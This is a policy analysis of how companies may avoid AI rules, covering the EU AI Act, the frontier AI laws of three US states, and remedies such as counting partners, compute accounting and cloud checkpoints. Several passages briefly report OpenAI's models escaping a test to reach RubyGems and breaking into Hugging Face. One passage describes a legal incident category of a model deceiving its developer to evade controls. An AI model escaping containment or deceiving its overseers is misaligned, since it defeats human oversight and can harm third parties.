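A recall would also do little about a purely internal model, since it isn't on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that even with a released model, a developer can say it has fixed the problem or switched to a different model. Pandit thinks regulators should set out what they could require to prevent further incidents, possibly including limits on internet access.

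The AI Office has a small staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, and Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Ireland's privacy regulator has about twice as many staff as the whole office and still takes years over large cases. The AI Office supervises far fewer companies, but its cases require rare technical skills. Companies also do not always disclose what the office needs to know. According to Soares, OpenAI failed to submit a required report about a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software.

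### The delay for high-risk systems

Companies have more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk systems. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law from the European Parliament and Council, postponed these rules by 16 months for uses such as hiring and education, and by 12 months for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the European Commission, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second.

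Any company can benefit from the delay without restructuring. The delay may also encourage some to launch early, because the Act generally covers high-risk systems already on the market when the rules take effect only if their design later changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring system in November 2027 could avoid duties that a competitor launching a month later would face. This advantage should fade as the older system needs major updates, but until then companies with a finished product would gain most.

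Once the rules apply, their effect will depend heavily on national authorities. The Commission has said that member states must properly designate and fund them. If some countries do this much better than others, similar companies could face very different chances of being inspected.

### Choosing a national test programme

The Act also requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, programmes in which a company develops and tests an AI system under an authority's supervision before selling it. Authorities cannot fine a participant under the Act for violations during the programme if it follows the agreed plan and the supervising authority's guidance in good faith, but it remains liable for any damage it does to other people.

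Companies might look for the most lenient sandbox. They would not need to move their headquarters to join it, since the Act opens sandboxes to any provider that meets the selection criteria. Participation also has the same legal effect throughout the EU, so a company could use a report from a lenient authority in one country to support its case for selling in all 27. An authority that wants to attract AI companies would have a reason to be lenient.

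This is still a prediction, and the Act offers some protection against it. The Commission must set common rules for the sandboxes, and a sandbox report does not exempt a company from the high-risk requirements when it starts selling. A company might also choose a country because its officials know more about medical software or answer questions faster, which would be a good use of the system. To tell the difference, regulators could compare how often companies from each sandbox later break the rules.

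A large company has the lawyers to study every country's sandbox programme and apply to several. But small firms usually get free access, and those based in the EU get priority, so sandboxes may be worth more to them than to large companies.

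## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's AI Act, but three states have passed laws on the most advanced models. California passed the first, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share much of its wording. All three cover developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The strictest duties apply only to those developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

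### Two thresholds and two sets of duties

The compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP covers the original training run plus any later fine-tuning or other material changes by the developer, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A company that trained a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and then used another 4 × 10^25 to improve it would exceed the threshold. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 FLOP, so the term applies before the run finishes.

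Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers must also tell the state about critical safety incidents and must not mislead people about catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means the risk of a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only certain kinds of model behavior, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight.

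A "large frontier developer", one with revenue above $500 million, must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it tests for and reduces catastrophic risk. It must summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a frontier model, and the duties extend to models it uses only internally.

Affiliates' revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold. All three laws define an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or through intermediaries. As with the debit-card cap, a contract partner is not normally an affiliate.

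The main differences are in timing and enforcement, as the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* show:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for the framework and audit |
| Time to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
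| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Large developers must register and pay fees | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit of large developers | No | No | Yes |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Yes | No | Yes |

Illinois's governor signed its law on 6 July 2026 despite strong opposition from the Trump administration (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law gives the auditor access to the developer's unredacted documents and bars either from having a financial interest in the other. The public gets a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report.

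The civil penalties for breaking the safety and reporting rules apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident has broken the law, but the attorney general cannot seek these penalties from it, so its expected penalty *pF* in the break-even calculation is zero. However, California lets employees of any frontier developer sue if the company retaliates against them for reporting a danger.

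The penalties are also low for large companies. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that could owe it, while the EU can fine a general-purpose model developer up to 3% of revenue.

### What New York removed

New York's governor approved the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendment in March 2026, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The original version had no revenue test. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models, as Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) explains.

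To be covered by the original act, a model generally had to exceed both 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in computing costs, but the act also covered models distilled from larger ones. The amendment removed the cost threshold and the coverage of distilled models, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

These two changes have opposite effects on how many models the law covers. At the chip prices used earlier for the EU threshold, 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. If prices halved, the same training run would cost about $70 million, and the amended act would cover the model even though the original would have exempted it. Removing distilled models narrowed the law, because they can be very capable without a large training run of their own.

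### A hypothetical distilled model

Suppose a company with $4 billion in revenue trains a large model with 6 × 10^26 FLOP and uses it only internally. It then trains a smaller model from scratch on the large one's outputs, using 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and sells access to the smaller model, which can do most of what the large one can.

The small model is below the threshold. The laws add up the computing a developer uses to modify "a preceding foundation model", but here the company used the large model to write training material and did not modify it. The result could be different if the company made the small model by pruning, which means cutting parts out of the large one. That looks much more like a modification, and if it is one, the large model's original 6 × 10^26 operations would count.

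Several duties therefore do not apply to the product that customers use. The company does not have to publish a report when it releases the small model, or summarise any assessment of that model's catastrophic risks. It does not have to publish a release report for the large model either, because it has not made that model available to anyone else. If the small model helped someone to kill 60 people, the incident-reporting rules would not require the company to tell the state. California and Illinois encourage such reports for models below the threshold but do not require them.

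The company is still a large frontier developer because it trained the large model. It must have a framework for that model, protect its weights from theft and summarize for the state the risks of using it internally. California's employee protections also cover dangers from any foundation model, including one below the threshold, so an employee responsible for safety could report dangers from the small model and still be protected.

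If a start-up instead bought access to the large model and distilled it, the start-up would have no duties as a frontier developer. The large model's developer would keep its own duties but would not have to report on the start-up's copy. New York's original act might not have covered the start-up either, since 4 × 10^25 FLOP costs about $56 million, well short of $100 million. The act would have applied to the large company, which had spent far more.

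### A hypothetical laboratory with a wealthy backer

For the second example, suppose a laboratory has revenue of $80 million. A technology company with revenue of $50 billion gives it $2 billion in cash and computing time in return for a non-voting 20% stake with no board seats and the right to sell the laboratory's models through its cloud service. The laboratory trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

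The laboratory is a frontier developer, but it counts as a large one only if its backer is an affiliate. That depends on control, which none of the three laws defines. Bank regulators have a test for control, based partly on owning a quarter of the voting shares. Under these laws, an attorney general would have to argue from the facts, perhaps that a laboratory that cannot train anything without its backer's computers is not really independent.

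If the argument fails, the laboratory doesn't need a safety framework, risk summaries or an Illinois audit. It must still publish the short report, disclose incidents and avoid misleading statements, but it faces no civil penalty if it doesn't. It also doesn't have to register. New York and Illinois require privately held large developers to list everyone who owns 5% or more of them. That list would reveal the backer, but only companies already over the revenue threshold have to file.

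If the backer has never trained a frontier model itself, it has no duties under these laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, license or host someone else's model are not frontier developers. If the backer has trained its own frontier model, it remains a large frontier developer, but its framework only has to cover its own models.

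A state might still be able to apply its law to the backer in two ways. The definition of a frontier developer includes a person who "initiated the training" of a model, so a company that ordered the run and supplied the computers might qualify. New York and Illinois also define a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", which could let them treat the laboratory and its backer as one developer with more than $50 billion in revenue. Both arguments are untested, and an ordinary investor could reasonably reply that paying for research is not the same as doing it.

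The laboratory would probably lose its exemption if its model sold well, but not immediately, because the test uses the previous calendar year's revenue. Its revenue also depends on how it sells the model. If customers pay $1.2 billion through the backer's cloud service and only the laboratory's 40% share counts as its revenue, it has $480 million, just below the threshold.

New York's original act would have covered this laboratory whatever its revenue, because training the model costs about $420 million at the earlier prices, which is above the act's $100 million spending threshold. Spending on computing is a better measure of resources than revenue for a company funded by investors, but a spending test would not cover a company that only distils other models.

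### The case for sparing smaller developers

California's legislature wanted to warn the public about risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". As with the AI Act, a fixed compliance cost is a greater burden for a company with little revenue. An article in Lawfare argues more generally that early AI rules may protect existing firms, because those firms can comply most easily.

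Exempting smaller developers also helped SB 53 pass. An analysis for the California State Assembly reports that, to address opponents' concerns, legislators raised the revenue threshold and dropped a plan to require independent audits starting in 2030. Illinois later adopted an audit requirement that starts two years earlier than California's would have.

The compute threshold is the main reason small companies are exempt, since a company that cannot spend about $140 million on one training run will rarely reach it. The revenue threshold also exempts companies that can afford the run but supposedly cannot afford to comply. A compliance bill of $3 million would add about 2% to the cost of that run, so the hardship argument is fairly weak for these companies. It would be stronger for a university or nonprofit that received free computing time, and New York exempts academic research at its own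 universities.

Numerical thresholds have an advantage over vaguer tests because a developer can usually estimate a model's training compute before training starts, but may not know what the finished model can do. Outsiders have more trouble checking a developer's compute or revenue, since private companies don't have to publish either.

### How the compute line is drifting

The Biden administration first used the 10^26 figure in a 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had reached it. According to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Grok 3 became the first to pass it in February 2025. The think tank also cites a projection by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, that about 30 notable models will exceed the figure by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The legal definition would then cover far more models than the handful it was meant for.

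Fewer than 200 companies are likely to have strict duties, because one company can release many models and the revenue threshold will continue to exclude some developers. The number of companies that must publish short reports and disclose incidents should grow faster than the number that must have frameworks and audits.

The computing threshold is also becoming too high to cover some models. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability every year, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train in 2026 would take 5 × 10^25 in 2028. A developer could then build an equally dangerous model without any duties under these laws. Newer "reasoning" models add to the problem because they do much of their computing when they answer questions, and the threshold doesn't count that computing.

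California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It has to consider whether outsiders could verify that a company is covered, and whether the revenue test picks out "well-resourced" developers. The financed laboratory would be a good test of the second question. The department cannot change the definitions itself, whereas the European Commission can amend the EU's compute threshold.

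*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) treats which companies to cover as one of the main choices California faces in implementing SB 53. The Center for Data Innovation proposes that Congress ask the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to define coverage by dangerous capabilities and keep the definition up to date. That would deal better with distillation but make it harder for developers to know in advance whether the law applied to them.

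### Enforcement so far

Only California's law is in force, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has concentrated on OpenAI, which is far above both thresholds. In August 2026 he announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's models. He served a subpoena in September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). That month he also said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic, Cheng reported in *Rob Bonta* (2026).

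In November Bonta sued OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without enough safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public. The suit also calls OpenAI a public nuisance, according to the Associated Press' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is a general legal claim with no compute or revenue threshold, so a state could in principle also bring it against a distiller or a small laboratory.

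General law matters here because SB 53's reporting duty is narrow. Three of its four kinds of critical incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A break-in at another company that injured nobody and did less than $1 billion in damage would often fall outside all four, even if one of the largest developers was responsible.

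By 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing anonymised yearly reports on the incidents it reviews. The reports should give some idea of how often companies use the reporting system, but without names they may not show whether smaller developers are ignoring it.

### The federal layer

President Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI. His order said that 50 different sets of rules would make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, according to UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. Congress had not passed a federal law by June 2026, and states kept legislating, as Levy reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Michigan and Massachusetts have considered similar frontier bills, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks.

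The three state laws are less of a patchwork than the order suggests, since they use the same thresholds and impose nearly the same duties. A developer could probably write one framework that complies with all of them, but that could change if states update their definitions separately.

The main federal proposal is the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It uses the 10^26 threshold and closely follows the state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Institute for Law and AI says the draft would give CAISI $100 million a year and put it in charge of transparency rules and a system of independent auditors. Because the draft keeps the same compute threshold, it would carry the distillation gap into federal law unless Congress added another test.

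Whether federal law should override state law is still in dispute. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the draft bill would not override recent state AI laws such as Illinois's. Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework, such as one proposed by Senator Maria Cantwell, will help consumers and industry only if it replaces state rules.

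SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The contract exception could exempt a company from some duties without a vote in Congress, but only if the contract's terms made compliance impossible.

By contrast, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) The Accord binds only the companies that signed it, no matter how powerful other companies' models are.

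The administration also has a framework for advanced models but had not published it by mid-October. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that this left it unclear which models the framework covers. Companies with access to the text would have an advantage over those that had to guess.

### Large firms, small firms or neither

As written, the state laws favour small firms, which have fewer duties and face almost no penalties. But the largest developers, like the banks that held plenty of capital anyway, would gain little from avoiding the rules. California's legislature found that these developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so the laws mostly require them to continue and to be more consistent.

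OpenAI's own proposal supports this. In June 2026 it suggested putting the California, New York and Illinois rules into federal law and then barring states from adding their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). OpenAI would be unlikely to propose this if it found the rules very costly. But it may also have accepted them to prevent stricter state laws, which would benefit large developers in a way that can't be seen from the thresholds.

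Large firms could gain from distilling models or financing a laboratory, as in the two hypothetical examples, but the compliance savings alone would hardly justify either. Companies distil models because small ones are cheaper to run, and they invest in laboratories to get access to good models. The lighter duties are a side effect. No one has yet documented a company choosing either arrangement to avoid these laws, but two of the three are not yet in force, so companies have had little time to do so.

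The clearest beneficiaries are new laboratories that have billions from investors but little revenue. Companies that have just passed $500 million in revenue have the best reason to complain. New York and Illinois divide their administrative costs among large developers "pro rata" without specifying in proportion to what. If the shares were equal, a company with $600 million in revenue would pay as much as one with $60 billion. Even so, if fees, staff and audits cost the smaller company a total of $5 million a year, that would be less than 1% of its revenue and unlikely to deter it from growing.

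## Ways to write AI rules that are harder to avoid

The gaps in the state laws come from choices about whom to cover, and legislators could choose differently. In the break-even calculation, a firm that hands over *q* units of work gains *q*(*k* − *pF* − *m*) − *S*. A remedy therefore has to lower the compliance cost *k* the firm avoids, raise the partner's expected penalty *pF* or margin *m*, or raise the fixed cost *S*. In the running example, *k* was $10, *pF* was $4 and *m* was $3, which left a saving of $3 a unit.

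### The same rule for whoever does the work

The most direct remedy is to apply a rule to an activity regardless of who performs it. A previously exempt partner then pays the same $10 a unit to comply. The covered firm would have saved $7 a unit by using that partner, but now loses $3 unless the partner is better at the work. The remedy does not affect a partner that breaks the law, since the rule already covered it.

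Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, offer a framework for regulating AI companies by role, regardless of which company fills it. Google, for example, rents out computing, supplies data, develops models and sells applications, so it would have separate duties for each role. They warn that where new firms can easily enter a market, rules for established firms alone may shift activity to "less scrupulous providers". The loan and mortgage cases partly support this warning. Business did move to nonbanks, but the evidence that nonbanks were worse lenders is mixed.

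This remedy can be expensive for small firms. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes HB 1709, a bill Texas considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to write risk plans and impact assessments wherever AI could materially affect someone's access to jobs, credit or other services. The bill also covered small steps towards a decision, so an employer that advertised a job on social media might have needed both documents for the platform's algorithm. It would have exempted small businesses from the duties on users, but this reopened the gap, because a large employer might have handed its recruitment to an exempt agency.

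### When a rule covers only half the chain

A rule for one company in a supply chain can also change what the others spend on safety, even if everyone obeys it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a "generalist" that builds a general-purpose AI model and a "specialist" that adapts it for a particular use. They act in this order:

1. The regulator sets a minimum safety level for one or both companies.
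2. The companies agree how to divide the revenue.
3. The generalist decides how safe to make the model.
4. The specialist decides how much safety to add.

Either company can walk away, and then both earn nothing. In the simplest version, if the generalist brings safety to *x* and the specialist raises it to *y*, the product earns *y*. The generalist spends *x*² and the specialist spends (*y* − *x*)², so each extra bit of safety costs more than the last.

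If the companies divide the revenue equally and there is no regulation, each adds safety until a little more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue, which happens at 0.25. The product's safety reaches 0.5, and each company earns about 0.19.

Now the regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.49, slightly less than the two were already achieving. If they still divide the revenue equally, the generalist can stop spending on safety. The specialist then has to reach 0.49 on its own, which costs it 0.240 of its 0.245 revenue, so it barely stays in business. The generalist now earns 0.245. Without the rule, it could not have earned this much while spending nothing on safety, because the specialist would have added only 0.25 and the product would have earned much less.

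Laufer and colleagues also let the companies renegotiate the division of revenue to maximise their joint profit, with these results:

| | No minimum | Specialist must reach 0.49 | Generalist must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Generalist's share of revenue | 50% | 88% | 50% |
| Safety of the generalist's model | 0.25 | 0.245 | 0.50 |
| Safety of the final product | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
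| Generalist's profit | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.19 | 0 | 0.25 |

The rule for the specialist alone lowers safety by only 2%, but it nearly doubles the generalist's profit and leaves the specialist with none. A weaker rule can reduce safety more. A minimum of 0.38, for example, would reduce it to 0.38 if the companies kept dividing the revenue equally. A minimum above 0.5 can't reduce the safety of any product that reaches the market, because the specialist has to meet it or leave.

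With suitable minimums for both companies, safety doubles and both earn more. Each wanted the other to spend more on safety but could not hold it to a promise, and the rule solves that problem. This may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some minimum safety requirement for the specialist backfires however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. The proof covers costs that rise with the square of the safety added. It also requires the generalist to move first, knowing that the specialist will make up the difference. The model has only one generalist, so the specialist can't switch to a safer supplier, and it assumes perfect enforcement, so nobody breaks the rule.

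*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) changes several of these assumptions and does not find the effect. In Tsoy's model, several firms compete to sell products built on one provider's AI model, and they negotiate the AI model's price after the provider has invested in safety. A minimum standard for either the provider or the firms raises investment in safety. Strict standards also reduce profits and could drive the provider out of the market. The analysis covers everyday failures, such as bad advice from a chatbot, but not catastrophic ones.

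Both results are theoretical, so they show only that a rule may backfire, which is a risk to check for. The EU's AI Act reduces this risk somewhat. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that when a customer makes a system high-risk and so takes over the provider's duties, the original provider must still cooperate. But a duty to cooperate is weaker than a minimum standard, so the original provider could still leave most of the safety work to its customer.

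### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply frontier AI rules to large developers rather than to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Their sample law covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A covered company could not escape its duties by selling a smaller model, because they would apply to everything it develops.

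A rule that covers only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP can miss capable smaller ones. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, could beat many larger models at coding but was almost certainly below that threshold. Training compute is also becoming harder to define. Regulators have to decide, for example, whether to count failed runs or the compute one model uses to generate training data for another. If states decide differently, one state's law could cover a model that another's doesn't.

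The spending test would at least partly deal with both hypothetical examples from the state laws. The company that distilled its large model would have to report on the small one too, if it spent enough on research. The laboratory with a wealthy backer would be covered despite its low revenue if it spent more than $1 billion of its $2 billion in a year. But a start-up that distilled someone else's model would still have no duties.

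A narrower fix would keep the compute threshold and change what counts towards it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting the compute used for the "teacher" model in distillation and for discarded versions of the new model. The small model's total in the hypothetical example would then include the large one's 6 × 10^26 operations. This change could also cover the start-up, though the start-up might have to estimate the compute used to develop a model it only rents.

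A large company might try to divide its research spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, such as the common-control tests in banking. They also think the split would be obvious, since few companies can plausibly claim to be at the frontier. That is a good answer for subsidiaries, but Chime's partner banks show that a control test can miss companies linked by contract rather than ownership.

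This proposal puts almost no burden on honest small firms, because the spending threshold is so high. Its main weakness is that dangerous capabilities could spread to companies well below the frontier, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. They cite financial regulation as a precedent for regulating companies, but in the loan cases business moved to funds outside the regulated groups.

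### Counting partners and making customers liable

Legislators could write size thresholds that count contract partners as well as affiliates. A small partner working for a large firm would then lose its exemption and have to pay *k*. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) treats moving work across company boundaries as a normal response to rules that get stricter as risk rises, so a test based only on ownership encourages firms to contract the work out.

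Counting partners is difficult because almost every small firm has a large customer or supplier. A ten-person company that labels data for a frontier developer should not need a frontier developer's safety framework. A workable test might count a partner only when it does the regulated activity on the larger firm's behalf. The European Commission's guidelines come close, since they treat further development by a contractor as the original provider's own.

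Regulators would also have to find the partners. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses the term "accountability horizon" to describe how little companies can see of the supply chain beyond the firms they have contracts with. If a developer buys data from a broker that hired a scraper, the developer may not know the scraper's name. There is little evidence on how well this remedy works, because the debit-card cap and the state AI laws both extend only to companies linked by control.

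Making the firm that ordered the work liable avoids some of these problems, because that firm then has its own reason to investigate. One version is joint and several liability, under which a claimant can collect the full amount from any of the responsible companies. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest it for AI outputs that are harmful in any context.

In the earlier calculation, with 10 million units and a partner worth $100 million, a regulator could collect only $10 of the $80 penalty on each unit. If joint liability makes the large firm pay the other $70, its expected cost rises by $3.50 a unit and its total gain falls from $62 million to $27 million. Joint liability therefore removes the advantage of using a partner too poor to pay, but the large firm still saves money because the chance of a penalty is low.

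*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's work on accidents to AI supply chains. It argues that if several parties could each reduce a harm, any party that bears none of the loss will invest too little in preventing it. At present, for example, a person who approves an AI agent's last step may be liable for an error while the designer of the faulty component that caused it is not.

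Honest small suppliers could lose a lot of business, because customers worried about liability may drop firms they don't know. Websites seem to have done this with smaller vendors when GDPR enforcement began. A law could instead require thinly funded suppliers to carry insurance, but insurers have little experience of AI accidents and may not be able to tell which suppliers take care. Careful start-ups might then pay about the same premiums as careless ones.

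### Phasing duties in

A single threshold makes the cost of complying jump from nothing to its full amount. Suppose a law costs a company $5 million a year once its revenue passes $500 million. A company with revenue of $499 million could lose money by growing slightly. If the duties instead phased in, costing 1% of revenue above $500 million up to the same $5 million, a company with revenue of $501 million would pay $10,000 and have almost no reason to stay below the threshold.

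The best evidence for this remedy comes from the banks that stayed just below the $10 billion threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that most risks vary continuously, while thresholds do not. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) instead proposes moving the boundary as technology changes, so that developers have less reason to stop just below a fixed figure.

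Phasing in a rule does little about partners far below the threshold. A bank with $3 billion in assets would still be exempt from the debit-card cap if the cap phased in between $8 billion and $12 billion. Some duties, such as having an outside audit, are also hard to apply in part. And if the phase-in starts below the old threshold, firms have to begin complying at a smaller size.

The remedy probably matters less for frontier AI than for banks. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) expects compliance to cost a small fraction of what it takes to develop a frontier model. A company that can spend $140 million on a training run is unlikely to shrink the run just to avoid writing a report.

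### One enforcer, and cloud providers as checkpoints

Central enforcement gives every company the same chance *p* of a penalty wherever it is based. In the EU, developers of general-purpose models already can't choose their regulator, because the AI Office oversees them. Small firms gain from dealing with one authority and one set of forms. But if the central enforcer has too few staff, *p* is low everywhere, and companies can benefit from weak enforcement without moving.

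In the formula, a 5% chance of an $80 penalty deters as much as a 10% chance of a $40 one. But Curl and Rozenshtein cite research on crime which found that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity. They conclude that funding detection may deter more violations than raising fines. This applies especially to partners with few assets, which couldn't pay the higher fines anyway.

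A Lawfare article proposes a self-regulatory organisation for the United States whose rules would bind all frontier developers with the force of law. It would enforce its own rules, and companies could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Officials in the executive branch are considering such a body. The main objection is that the industry would capture it, but the article argues that careful design can prevent this. Large developers would probably have the most influence over it, because they have the most experts to lend it.

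A regulator also has to know who is training which models. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies renting out large amounts of computing power help enforce the rules. They could secure the models on their machines, record how much computing each customer uses, verify what customers tell regulators, and in some cases cut off customers that break the rules. Airlines already do similar work when they check passengers' identities, as do banks when they look for money laundering.

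Cloud providers have much of the necessary information in their billing records and basic technical data. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably tell a large training run from ordinary use of a finished model and estimate how much computing it took. Without access to a customer's code and data, providers could not see which data the customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. The proposal would cost most small firms little, because the checks are meant for very large workloads.

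Checkpoints would make it harder to hide a training run above the threshold, which raises *p*, but they wouldn't help with a distilled model lawfully below it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computing used to train the original model, so a dangerous modification could use too little to be noticed. A developer could also use a different provider for each stage of training, and each provider would see only part of the total unless they shared records.

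Many of the largest developers own their computers or have close ties to a company that does. For example, Microsoft is a partner of OpenAI, and Google and Amazon are partners of Anthropic. Heim and colleagues would apply the checks to internal use too, but a company has less reason to report a problem when it inspects itself or a laboratory it has invested in, so governments would need to audit the checks.

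The United States took a first step with President Biden's 2023 executive order, which called for cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report those training highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. More recent work also looks further up the supply chain. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that Nvidia has at least 80% of the market for AI chip design, so controls on chips would involve fewer companies than controls on cloud computing. But chip controls are blunt, because the same chips have both harmless and dangerous uses.

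### Anti-avoidance clauses

Tax law deals with artificial arrangements by letting officials or courts disregard them. Britain has had a general rule against abusive tax arrangements since 2013. In 2010 the US Congress wrote into law a test that judges had developed. The test requires a transaction to change the taxpayer's economic position and to have a substantial purpose apart from saving tax.

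A similar clause in an AI law could lead to penalties for deals that are now lawful. The larger the penalty, the smaller the share of deals a court would have to catch to remove the gain from avoiding the rule. If a firm saves $7 a unit by using an exempt partner, and a court can only make it pay the $10 it avoided, the court would have to catch 70% of such deals. With a further penalty of $20 a unit, it would have to catch 23%.

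The clause also has to cover the right company. The ban on circumventing the debit-card cap, for example, doesn't apply to Chime or its partner banks. Even a broader clause might not cover the distilled model or the financed laboratory, since both arrangements have a real business purpose.

Vague rules are harder to avoid, but they also make it harder for honest firms to comply, especially small ones. A small firm may need a legal opinion before it signs an ordinary contract, and it has fewer units over which to spread the cost. At the extreme, officials don't publish their criteria at all. According to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group ARI, the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on unspecified grounds. A company can't design a model to fall just outside criteria it hasn't seen, but a careful developer can't be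 sure of meeting them either.

### Loosening the rule, and whether strict rules drive AI abroad

A government can also lower the compliance cost, *k*, until moving the work saves nothing. In the running example, it would have to fall from $10 to $7 if the partner breaks the law, and to $3 if the partner is exempt. Small firms would have less paperwork, but those whose income depends on their exemption would lose business. For instance, if large banks could charge higher card fees, Chime would have less need for small banks.

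This is the right remedy if the rule wasn't worth having in the first place. Otherwise, it ends the arbitrage by giving up the protection. The loan case so far suggests that it may not bring the work back either.

Pressure to loosen AI rules often comes from the fear that companies will go abroad. In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold argue that governments face a trade-off between the risks of arbitrage and fragmentation. They describe regulation as a sequence of decisions in which a government passes a rule, companies comply or evade it, and the government then tolerates the evasion or extends its enforcement, for example to foreign companies whose products affect its citizens. Companies that find the extended enforcement too costly can leave the market.

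If a government tolerates differences between countries' rules, companies can exploit them. If it applies its own rules wherever its citizens use a product, companies may need a separate version for each country and lose the savings from building one model for everybody. Countries can reduce both problems by agreeing on common rules, but they disagree about what they want and compete for the same industry. Lancieri and colleagues therefore expect "strategic fragmentation", in which governments keep control of areas like computing infrastructure and training data but cooperate where it benefits them.

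The trade-off is plausible, though some of the examples are weaker than the theory. For instance, Lancieri and colleagues write that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator, but the evidence shows slow and somewhat lenient enforcement more clearly than capture. They also mention that Meta and Apple, citing legal uncertainty, delayed or avoided launching AI models in Europe. That is evidence that rules can keep products out of a market, but it doesn't show that either company moved its research.

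Companies can avoid a rule on developing AI models by relocating, but a rule on selling them is harder to avoid this way. The AI Act applies to models sold in the EU wherever they were trained, and Yew and colleagues note that some scholars see this as an attempt to stop companies from avoiding the Act by relocating. A developer that moves from Paris to California but keeps its European customers still has to comply. If complying costs €30 million a year and its European profit is €100 million, it would still profit by staying in the market. A rule on models that a company uses only internally is easier to avoid, because the company could use them only abroad.

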